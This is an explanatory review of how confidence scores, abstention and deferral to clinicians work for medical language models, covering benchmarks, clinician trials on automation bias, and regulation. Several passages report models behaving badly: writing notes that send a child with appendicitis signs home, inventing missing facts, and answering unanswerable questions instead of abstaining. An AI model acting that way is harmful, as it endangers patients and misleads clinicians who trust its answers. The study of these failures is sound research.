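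The evidence on change comes from movie ratings. Doku trained a model on older ratings, tested it on newer ones, and measured confidence by how many earlier ratings the model had for a user and a movie. Withholding the least certain 10% of predictions reduced the average error from 1.027 to 1.021 rating points, but withholding 25% raised it to 1.035. Having many old ratings evidently did not protect against errors when tastes changed. Updating the thresholds with recent ratings did not help, because it did not change how the predictions ranked by confidence. Disagreement among five separately trained models was a better measure. Withholding the 25% of predictions with the most disagreement reduced the error from 1.024 to 1.001.

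Movie ratings are weak evidence about patients, but the problem of order applies to medicine too. A rare disease is like a movie with few ratings, and a score that reflects how little the model has learned about the disease could flag the case. A new disease that resembles flu is more like a change in taste. The model has seen many similar patients, nearly all of whom had flu, so a threshold on the score may not separate the new disease from flu.

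## Choosing to decide, ask or defer

A threshold with a statistical guarantee, like ProbeGuard's, keeps the error rate below a target, but someone still has to choose the target. That choice depends on how much an error costs compared with a review. If q is the probability that the model's answer is right, a hospital should defer a case when

(1 − q) × cost of an error > cost of a review

Suppose an error is as bad as 20 reviews. Deciding and deferring are then equally good when 1 − q = 1/20, so the hospital should defer every case with a confidence below 95%. The threshold would be 80% if an error were as bad as 5 reviews, and 99% if it were as bad as 100.

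A threshold of 95% falls inside the range where stated confidence clusters, so the decision would often depend on whether the model happened to write 90 or 95. Miscalibration is also a serious problem at this threshold. If answers given with 95% confidence are right only 85% of the time, the average loss from errors is equivalent to 3 reviews per answer, and the rule still accepts them all.

The rule also assumes that a review always corrects the error. If clinicians who see a flagged case catch only half the errors, a review prevents half as much harm, and the threshold falls to 90%.

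Finally, q has to refer to the decision that could hurt the patient. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) asked five models to write notes sending a 5-year-old home with oral antibiotics, although the child had a fever and clear signs of appendicitis. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 complied, sometimes while naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis. If q had referred to that diagnosis, a high value would have been justified, and the dangerous plan would still have gone ahead.

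### The workload a flag creates

Suppose a model answers 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. A flag based on its confidence catches 70% of the wrong answers and also 20% of the right ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 70 | 30 |
| Right answers | 180 | 720 |
| Total | 250 | 750 |

A doctor reviews the 250 flagged cases and finds 70 errors, but misses 30 in the cases that weren't flagged. Reviewing 250 cases at random would find about 25 errors, so the flag is useful, but the doctor finds nothing wrong in 72% of the flagged cases.

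If the hospital counts one error as equal to 20 reviews, using the flag gives a total of 250 reviews + 30 errors × 20 = 850, compared with 2,000 for reviewing nothing and 1,000 for reviewing everything. Reviewing everything gives the lowest total if an error counts as more than 25 reviews, and reviewing nothing does if it counts as less than about 3.6.

A more accurate model would hardly reduce this workload. If it made 20 errors in 1,000 cases, the same flag would select 14 wrong answers and 196 right ones. The doctor would still read 210 cases, but only one in 15 would contain an error.

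### When another question is worth asking

A model that is unsure can sometimes ask the patient for more information instead of deferring. Suppose it gives appendicitis a probability of 80%, and an error again costs 20 reviews. Diagnosing appendicitis now would cost 4 reviews on average, and deferring would cost 1. A question about diarrhea costs a tenth of a review. There is a 75% chance that the patient has none, which raises appendicitis to 98%, and a 25% chance that the patient has it, which lowers appendicitis to 26%. The model can then diagnose in the first case, at an expected cost of 0.4, and defer in the second:

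0.1 + 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.65

Asking is therefore the best choice. It would be a waste if the model had to defer whatever the patient answered.

Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, tested how three current models choose among these actions. They showed the models the records of 50 synthetic patients, covering 49 diseases, at four levels of completeness from 25% to 100%, which made 200 states. The models saw a list of possible diseases but were not told how much of the record was missing. A model that chose to ask then saw the questions still unanswered in the record, picked one and received the answer. After that it had to diagnose or defer.

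| First choice | Diagnose | Ask | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5% | 65.0% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.0% | 33.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 53.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% |

At least two models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 states. A hospital that switched models could therefore see its number of deferred cases rise or fall severalfold, even with the same patients and instructions. The table doesn't show which model chose best, because the dataset has a correct diagnosis for each patient but no correct action. GPT ran with its reasoning switched off, which may have affected its choices.

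Qwen requested more information in half the cases where the record was complete, compared with 6% for Gemini and 2% for GPT. Nothing in Qwen's input showed that the record was complete, and a doctor with the same facts might have ordered a test. But a real system would need a rule for requests that nobody can fulfill.

To test whether Qwen asked useful questions, Yang and Wu reran its 105 answerable requests, replacing each with a question picked at random from the same list.

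| After the answer | Question chosen by Qwen | Random question |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis | 46 | 40 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 25 | 20 |
| Deferred | 34 | 45 |

Qwen gave a diagnosis 68% of the time after its own question and 57% after a random one, but this difference is inconclusive (p = 0.052). The effect on correctness is even weaker, since six of the 11 additional diagnoses were right and five were wrong. The two questions differed in 81 of the pairs, and Qwen's own question led to a better outcome in 16 of these and a worse one in 16.

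Qwen was right in 65% of the diagnoses it made after asking its own questions. When a wrong diagnosis counted as much as 20 reviews, Qwen should have made a diagnosis only if it was at least 95% likely to be right, so it decided far too readily after getting an answer.

Yang and Wu also gave Qwen the same 200 states with a plain choice between answering and abstaining.

| Outcome | Answer or abstain | Diagnose, ask or defer |
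|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| Abstained or deferred | 63 | 67 |
| Asked when nothing was left | not possible | 25 |

The option to ask made Qwen less useful without making it noticeably safer. Qwen avoided 14 of its original 32 errors, by deferring or by reaching the right diagnosis, but lost 43 of its 105 right diagnoses. It still gave 30 wrong diagnoses, and at least 12 of these were new, since at most 18 could be left over from the original 32. On complete records, wrong diagnoses fell from nine to two in 50, but Qwen had far fewer chances to be wrong because half of those cases ended in a request for information that did not exist.

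If an error counts as 20 doctor reviews, and a doctor takes over the 25 unanswered requests, the total is 703 reviews for the plain choice and 692 for the three-way choice, not counting the questions. Having a doctor see all 200 states would take only 200 reviews. Either policy is better than that only if an error counts as less than about four reviews. Both results are poor, but three-quarters of the states were incomplete by design, and Qwen could ask only one question where a doctor would ask several.

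Other research suggests that models are poor at noticing missing information. Yang and Wu cite MediQ, a 2024 benchmark in which a model can question a simulated patient. Telling models to ask follow-up questions made their diagnoses worse. Handler and colleagues tested five models on questions from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. When physicians had judged that more context was needed and nothing suggested danger, the models gave specific guidance too early in 73% to 96% of cases. When the question contained signs of an emergency, they did so in only 5% to 36% of cases.

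The models may therefore be reacting to signs of danger rather than to gaps in the patient's history. But the 73% to 96% figure probably overstates the harm. In one failure, Grok 3 answered a question about trembling hands with a list of possible causes, interim advice and a recommendation to see a doctor. Many patients would find that reasonable. Language models also did the grading.

### Passing uncertain nodules to an image model

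A hospital can also defer a case to a specialized model. *ConfTriage* (Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues, 2026) tests this with lung nodules, small growths that appear on CT scans and are usually harmless. The language model receives a sentence that a program builds from radiologists' ratings of features such as the nodule's size, position, shape and margins, but not the scan itself. It states a confidence, which Platt scaling converts into a calibrated probability p that the nodule is cancerous. If p is at least τ away from 50%, the language model's answer is used. Otherwise, an image model called Certain-Net decides. With τ = 0.28, the language model classifies a nodule as benign when p is 22% or lower and malignant when p is 78% or higher. It classified 76.5% of the 955 nodules at this setting, and the rest went to Certain-Net.

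The combination was 86.9% accurate and Certain-Net alone was 85.1% accurate, a difference of about 17 nodules. The best of five language models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, reached 83.0% alone. Certain-Net still had the highest AUROC for separating malignant from benign nodules (0.933 against 0.920 for the combination). The 76.5% figure is also too high an estimate of the savings, because the hospital still has to train the image model and a radiologist still has to describe every nodule.

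To set τ, the researchers tried values from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.01 and plotted F1, a score that combines missed cancers and false alarms, against the share of cases that the language model settled. They chose the value at the bend in the curve, beyond which referring more cases improved F1 little. They did not factor in how bad an error would be. A threshold of 78% fits the deferral rule only if an error is about 4.5 times as bad as a review, whether it is a missed cancer or a false alarm. If p is well calibrated, about one in five nodules just below the lower threshold is malignant, but the system calls them all benign.

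The paper's first theorem puts a limit on the true error rate. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ observed error + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Each of the five test groups had 191 nodules, so the margin is 8.9 points at δ = 0.05. The observed error averaged 13.1%, and the worst group had an error of 16.8% and an upper limit of 25.6%. The theorem assumes that the test cases are independent and that nobody used them to choose τ. Some patients had several nodules, so their cases may not be independent. The paper is inconsistent about how τ was chosen. One passage describes choosing it on separate calibration cases, and another describes choosing it on the pooled predictions for all the test cases. If the second description is right, correcting for the 51 values of τ tried would widen the margin to about 13.5 points and raise the worst group's limit to about 30%.

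Another theorem in the paper shows that the system uses deferral nearly as well as possible if p is close to the true probability for each nodule. Islam and colleagues treat a low ECE as a sign that this condition holds, but a model that gave every nodule a 55% chance of cancer, the share that were malignant in this dataset, would also have an ECE of 0.

The test also excluded nodules that radiologists had given a middling malignancy rating, because the researchers considered the ambiguity irreducible. Those are the nodules for which a hospital would most want a deferral system. For the remaining nodules, the answers counted as correct were radiologists' opinions rather than biopsy results, so a language model that reads radiologists' descriptions may predict their opinions better than it predicts cancer.

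### Models that could abstain but rarely did

In ConfTriage, software applies the threshold. Another approach lets the model itself decide when to abstain, and several benchmarks measure how well this works.

*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) introduced MedAbstain, which adds an abstain option to exam questions. In some versions, GPT-4.1-mini also removed the fact most important to the answer. The table shows results for AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical questions, with accuracy measured without the abstain option.

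| Model | Accuracy, full question | Accuracy, fact removed | Abstained, full question | Abstained, fact removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| phi-4 | 55% | 45% | 1% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 54% | 43% | 14% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45% | 36% | 37% | 45% |

GPT-4.1 never abstained, although it got 40% of the altered questions wrong. Annotators checked 49 altered questions given to Qwen models and judged that an expert would have abstained on 38. The models abstained on five of those 38 and on two of the other 11.

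The prompt probably explains part of this. The models were told that exactly one option was correct and asked to "make your best effort and select the correct answer", which discourages abstaining. Removing a fact also did not always make a question unanswerable, since GPT-4.1 still got 60% right. Three other OpenAI models, including the much weaker GPT-4.1-nano, also abstained on none of the AMBOSS questions. These uniform zeros may reflect the prompt or the scoring more than the models.

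*LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems with its benchmark, MedQAbstain. The researchers removed the right answer and presented abstention as a safety decision with clinical consequences. Models still rarely abstained, even when the researchers hid the question and left only the options. Partial knowledge can't justify answering a question the model can't see, so this is stronger evidence that models choose an option simply because they are given a list.

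Training a model to reason can make it less likely to abstain when it should. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One example is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't given. On questions that called for abstention, two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. They often invented the missing facts, or expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. Allowing more reasoning generally raised accuracy but lowered abstention further. On questions from MediQ, some models almost never abstained when they should have.

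This fits the earlier explanation that rewards for correct answers teach models to guess. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain when it can't. However, the models in AbstentionBench are all old now, and a small language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, with 88% accuracy.

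Newer models still abstain too rarely. Handler and colleagues removed the right option from 250 MedQA questions and told the models to abstain if no option was appropriate. They then repeated the test with a safety prompt that encouraged the models to abstain when uncertain. The table shows how often each model chose a wrong option anyway.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
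| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% |

The safety prompt is worth using because it lowered accuracy on intact questions by an average of only 1 point for every model except Grok 3, which lost more. But even with the prompt, GPT-5.4 answered 42% of the questions that had no right answer, and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 65%.

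Instead of leaving this choice to the model, a hospital can ask it for a probability and have software defer the case when that probability is below a threshold. In the earlier test of GPT-5 on questions with no correct option, a confidence threshold would have caught most of the errors the model made when it didn't abstain. The threshold can also differ by kind of case, such as being higher for chest pain than for a rash. This method can't catch wrong answers in which the model is highly confident.

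### Abstention by doctors and by models

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender et al., 2026) compared how often doctors and models abstain. Ten physicians and nine language models graded short answers to 3,800 German exam-style questions as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to judge. The physicians also rated the difficulty of each question.

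The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine models abstained on at most 0.5% of answers overall. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two models that agreed most with the physicians' majority, never abstained.

This contrast is weaker evidence against the models than it looks. The graders judged other models' answers against a reference answer, which is easier than making a diagnosis. A neurologist may lack the expertise to grade a pediatrics question, while a language model has been trained on text about both fields. Gemini 3 Flash also agreed with the physicians' majority almost as well as a typical physician did (a kappa of 0.69 against 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement), so more abstention may have been unnecessary. The physicians' abstention rates varied widely on the hardest questions, with the middle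 half ranging from 7% to 41% of answers. The study did not test whether the physicians abstained on the answers they would have misjudged.

Abstaining more often does not by itself make a model safer. Two small models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-4B, abstained on 6.4% and 4.2% of answers, closer to the physicians' rates than any other model's. But Qwen3-4B abstained slightly less on the hardest questions than on the easiest, so its abstentions would have been a poor guide to which answers needed a doctor.

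## What clinicians do when a model flags a case

Deferring a case to a clinician only helps if the clinician then decides well. Simulations of deferral usually assume that clinicians told of a model's abstention will decide exactly as they would have without a model. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on 259 clinicians from nine US states.

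### Telling a clinician that the model has abstained

Each clinician read nine cases based on real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. The condition has three common causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient can have any combination of them, or none. For each case, the clinicians rated how likely each cause was and chose treatments.

Clinicians worked through the first three cases without a model. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw a model's score for every disease. The remaining 134 saw the same scores, except that the message "the model defers to you" replaced any score likely to mislead them. The model was a conventional classifier trained on chest X-rays and patient records, not a language model.

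The researchers chose by hand which scores to hide, to study the clinicians' reactions rather than the quality of a flag. They chose 28 of the model's 135 predictions, and the model was right on about 10% of those 28. The table shows how clinicians did on them. Missed diagnoses and treatments are shares of the patients who had the disease, and unnecessary ones are shares of those who did not.

| | No model | Wrong prediction shown | Model deferred |
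|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Unnecessary diagnoses | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unnecessary treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the model's wrong predictions brought clinicians' diagnostic accuracy almost back to what it was without a model. But clinicians missed significantly more treatments when the model deferred than when they had no model, and about as many as when they saw its wrong predictions. The rise in missed diagnoses, from 39% to 46%, was not statistically significant. The study is therefore good evidence that deferral can lead to missed treatments, but only suggestive evidence that it can lead to missed diagnoses.

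Deferral led to fewer errors than showing clinicians the wrong predictions, mainly by reducing unnecessary diagnoses and treatments. Tang and Chen cite the study as showing that deferral relocates errors rather than removing them, which is roughly true only when deferral is compared with having no model.

The comparison with no model is also the weaker of the two, because every clinician saw the cases without a model first, and tiredness or practice could have changed their later decisions. The choice between showing and hiding the wrong predictions was random, so the order of the cases can't explain the differences between those two groups.

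Jabbour and colleagues suggest several reasons for the missed treatments. Clinicians may have thought a deferral meant that the disease was absent, although they had to confirm beforehand that it did not. They may also have focused on the diseases with visible scores. If the screen shows a high score for pneumonia and nothing for heart failure, pneumonia comes to mind more easily. Clinicians also rated the cases as slightly harder when the model deferred (1.27 on a four-point scale, compared with 1.17 without a model), and slower, more deliberate thinking may have led to mistakes.

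If the message itself causes the problem, a hospital could pass a deferred case to a doctor without mentioning the model. The doctor would then work as if there were no model. This only works if the model withholds its whole answer, because a doctor who sees scores for two diseases out of three can tell that one is missing.

A real flag would also hide some right predictions, and those help clinicians. Where the model was mostly right, seeing its predictions raised diagnostic accuracy from 80% to 86%. Hiding a wrong prediction therefore gains about 8 points of accuracy (from 56% to 64%), while hiding a right one loses about 6. If w is the share of hidden predictions that are wrong, hiding them helps only when

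8w > 6(1 − w), or w > 43%

In the earlier workload example, 28% of the flagged answers were wrong. Hiding those answers from doctors who decide every case themselves would have slightly lowered the doctors' accuracy. This calculation is rough because the accuracy figures have wide margins of error and it treats a missed disease as no worse than an unnecessary diagnosis. Still, it suggests that a flag with many false alarms should add a warning to the answer instead of hiding it.

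### Wrong answers without a flag

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where a clinician follows wrong advice despite contrary evidence, and errors of omission, where a clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt. When a model is confidently wrong, a doctor may make either mistake, by following the wrong diagnosis or by skipping a check because no warning appeared.

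Wrong AI suggestions can make radiologists much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

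Training in AI doesn't fully protect doctors either. Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran a randomized trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (*NEJM AI*, 2026). The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. One group received the recommendations unmodified. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

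Three physicians graded the participants' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with faulty ones, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct 90.5% of the time in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other group.

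The 14-point difference is between physicians given good advice and physicians given faulty advice. The trial had no group working without a model, so it doesn't show how much worse the physicians did than they would have done alone. But the faulty advice contained errors in only half the cases. If the two groups did equally well on the other half, the loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger still.

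These experiments matter for any system that flags uncertain cases, because its worst errors are the ones it doesn't flag. In the workload example, 30 of 750 unflagged answers were wrong, or one in 25. A doctor who reads them will see a long run of correct answers before each wrong one, much as in the mammography experiment, where the first ten suggestions were correct. The more reliable the unflagged answers are, the less reason the doctor has to question the next one. A hospital therefore shouldn't count on doctors to catch unflagged errors, even if they sign off on every answer.

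A flag may even make this worse if doctors assume that unflagged answers have passed a check. None of these experiments tested that. A hospital could estimate how many errors the flag misses by having doctors diagnose a random sample of unflagged cases before they see the model's answer.

### Showing the answer with a warning

Qazi's group has since tested a confidence signal directly. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 AI-trained physicians received six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. The intervention combined a general reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks with a numeric accuracy rating and a colored traffic light for each case. The rating and the light both came from the average rating by three language models from different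 families. A control group saw only the recommendations.

The physicians who received the reminder and the traffic-light signal scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the most direct evidence here that a confidence signal can improve doctors' decisions about a language model's advice. However, the true gain could be small, and the trial can't separate the effects of the reminder and the signal because the same physicians received both.

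The inserted errors probably also made the signal look better than it would in practice. When a researcher changes a correct recommendation into a wrong one, three other models have a good chance of detecting the error, but they are less likely to detect one they would also have made. On the misleading orthopedic cases described earlier, most systems usually chose the same wrong option, so a traffic light based on them could have shown green for a wrong answer.

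The form of the advice also affects whether doctors follow it. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes an experiment in which 101 US radiologists each reviewed 20 real cases with CT or MRI images. A step-by-step explanation from the language model improved their accuracy the most. They were more likely to follow incorrect advice when it came as a differential diagnosis, which lists several possible diseases.

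That result is surprising because a list of alternatives should remind a doctor that the first diagnosis may be wrong. The list may look thorough, or step-by-step reasoning may make mistakes easier to find. Asking for several candidate diagnoses may therefore improve the confidence score but also make the displayed answer more persuasive. A hospital could calculate the score from the list without showing the list to the doctor.

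### How readers interpret the wording

Most people who use a language model see only its text, without a traffic light or percentage showing its confidence. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of a model's uncertainty readers pick up from text alone. They recruited 301 adults in the United States online, most of whom had no expertise in the subjects covered. The participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini to exam or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

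The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, while readers' estimates, based on the models' ordinary explanations, reached only 0.59 to 0.60. The explanations therefore failed to convey much of the models' information about likely errors. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

Longer explanations made this worse. Participants were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those that gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". But the extra text didn't help them judge which answers were right. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and that difference could easily be chance.

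Steyvers and colleagues then tested the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal probability. They had prompted the models to write "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" versions of each explanation, and showed each participant one version per question. Afterward they kept only the responses where the version happened to match the probability. Readers' estimates in this subset were better calibrated and better at separating right from wrong answers.

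However, the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across these experiments, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. A doctor with relevant knowledge could do better, and so could a patient who responds to a doubtful answer by calling a clinic instead of guessing. But a doctor reviewing a case outside their specialty may be in much the same position as these participants.

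Phrases also differ in strength in ways that are hard to predict. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer introduced by different phrases:

| Phrase before the answer | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |

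"Pretty sure" and "pretty confident" probably express the same level of confidence when a model writes them, but reliance differed by 32 points. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences mean little. The drop to 4% is too large to be chance, so a phrase like "I'm not sure, maybe" can lead people to disregard an answer almost completely. That would be a mistake if answers with that phrase are right 60% of the time.

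In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues tested how 404 members of the public responded to expressions of uncertainty in answers to medical questions. When a fictional search engine began its answers by expressing doubt in the first person, as in the title, participants agreed with it less often and answered more accurately. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Participants' accuracy improved because they followed fewer of the search engine's wrong answers, though they still followed some.

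Numbers avoid the ambiguity of phrases, but readers may not trust or understand them. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people answered medical questions with the help of a language model, and some saw numerical estimates of its uncertainty. Several complained that they couldn't tell where the numbers came from. Many used them as a rough cue for whether to check an answer rather than as a measure of reliability, and some simply trusted the AI. For readers who use a score to decide whether to check an answer, how well it ranks the answers matters more than how well it is calibrated.

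### Flags on real clinical records

Few hospitals have published results from using a confidence score to send a language model's live output to reviewers. The closest recent studies use existing records, and they provide more evidence on how many errors flagging could catch than on how much reviewer time it would save.

The most detailed study is *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (Oni, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026). Cancer researchers divide a patient's treatment into successive stages called lines of therapy, such as initial treatment and treatment after a relapse. GPT-5-mini read the treatment histories of 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and decided whether each change of drugs started a new line. Clinicians had already judged the same drug changes for an earlier study.

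The model's errors were concentrated in ambiguous cases. It made 56 errors in 780 decisions, but only three in the 488 cases where the patient switched to a different class of drug. When patients repeated one particular combination of two drug types, it made eight errors in 17 decisions. Clinicians considered 47% of these repeats to be new lines of treatment. A patient can pause and restart the same drugs because of a planned break or a relapse, and it's often unclear from the record which happened.

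Oni and colleagues calculated confidence from how often clinicians had overturned similar decisions, rather than from anything in the model. If clinicians have reviewed n similar decisions by the model and overturned e of them, the estimated chance of an error is

p = (e + 4π) / (n + 4)

Here π is a starting estimate based on how consistently clinicians decide that kind of drug change. Suppose clinicians have reviewed ten pauses and judged four to be new lines. The method adds one imaginary decision of each kind, so the estimated share of new lines is 5/12, or about 42%. If the model classifies the next pause as not a new line, π is 0.42. If clinicians overturned three of six earlier decisions like this one, p is (3 + 4 × 0.42) / 10, or about 0.47, and confidence is 53%. The overall confidence for a patient is the product of the confidences for all their drug changes.

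The researchers simulated a review in which clinicians check the least confident patients first. Each completed review updates the confidence scores, and the model receives the clinicians' decisions as examples. The table shows how many patients clinicians would have to review to reduce the share of all patients with an uncorrected error to 5% or less.

| Order of review | Patients reviewed |
|---|---|
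| Random | 81.9% |
| Lowest stated confidence first | 62.2% |
| Least support from clinicians' decisions first | 44.6% |
| Patients with errors first | 29.8% |

Using the model's stated confidence to order the reviews reduced their number by about a quarter compared with random order. Using the record of clinicians' decisions reduced it by nearly half. The last row is only a limit for comparison, since no one could know in advance exactly where the errors are.

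This approach also handles one kind of novel case well. Until clinicians have reviewed an example of a particular drug change, the program gives that change 50% confidence, regardless of the model's own confidence. But the program has to recognize the change as new. If it groups an unusual case with a familiar pattern, it gives the case that pattern's high confidence, a weakness it shares with rescaled scores.

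The saving may be smaller in practice. The simulation measures it in patients rather than time, and the patients it sends to clinicians first tend to have long or disputed histories, which probably take longer to read. The simulation also uses decisions that clinicians had made for another study. A reviewer who sees the model's decision may be inclined to accept it because of automation bias. The system would then count that acceptance as evidence that the model was right, which could raise the confidence scores.

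*Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports* (Aguirre-Chavez, Malkasian et al., 2026) used a language model to extract the degree of narrowing in each coronary artery from written CT reports. Judged against radiologists' readings of the same reports, the model made 110 errors on 1,077 arteries, all but seven by one step on a six-step scale. A small gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens was the best sign of an error. Adding this gap to disease severity, arterial calcium and the artery involved as predictors of extraction errors raised the AUROC by 0.06.

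The gap did not significantly improve predictions of whether the CT finding would disagree with a later angiogram, a more reliable test in which a doctor injects dye into the arteries. Of the 42 arteries where the two tests disagreed and a radiologist's reading was available, the model had extracted the finding correctly from the CT report for 38. When a record has no flag, a reviewer can therefore conclude that the model probably read the report correctly, but not that the report is right about the patient's arteries.

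*AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) reports a review by people, though of clinical trial protocols rather than patient records. Two experts checked the 40 extracted items with the lowest confidence and 24 others chosen at random. They found errors in five of the 40 low-confidence items and none of the 24 random ones.

These numbers are too small to show that the flag worked. A useless flag would still have caught all five errors in its 40 items about 9% of the time. Finding no errors in 24 random items is also weak reassurance about the rest, because that result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 12%.

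### What regulators ask for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly, and decide to disregard that output. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 13 requires instructions that state the system's accuracy, but neither article requires a confidence score for each answer.

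U.S. law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration interprets this exemption in its 2026 guidance. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. A confidence score alone can't meet this condition, because a doctor can't tell from "95%" which findings led to the diagnosis.

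Both sets of rules depend on a person able and willing to disagree with the software. The physicians in the first trial by Qazi's group were trained to evaluate AI output, could ignore the recommendations, and had other diagnostic resources. Faulty advice still lowered their scores, so a hospital could formally meet such rules and still have doctors who follow errors the software states confidently.
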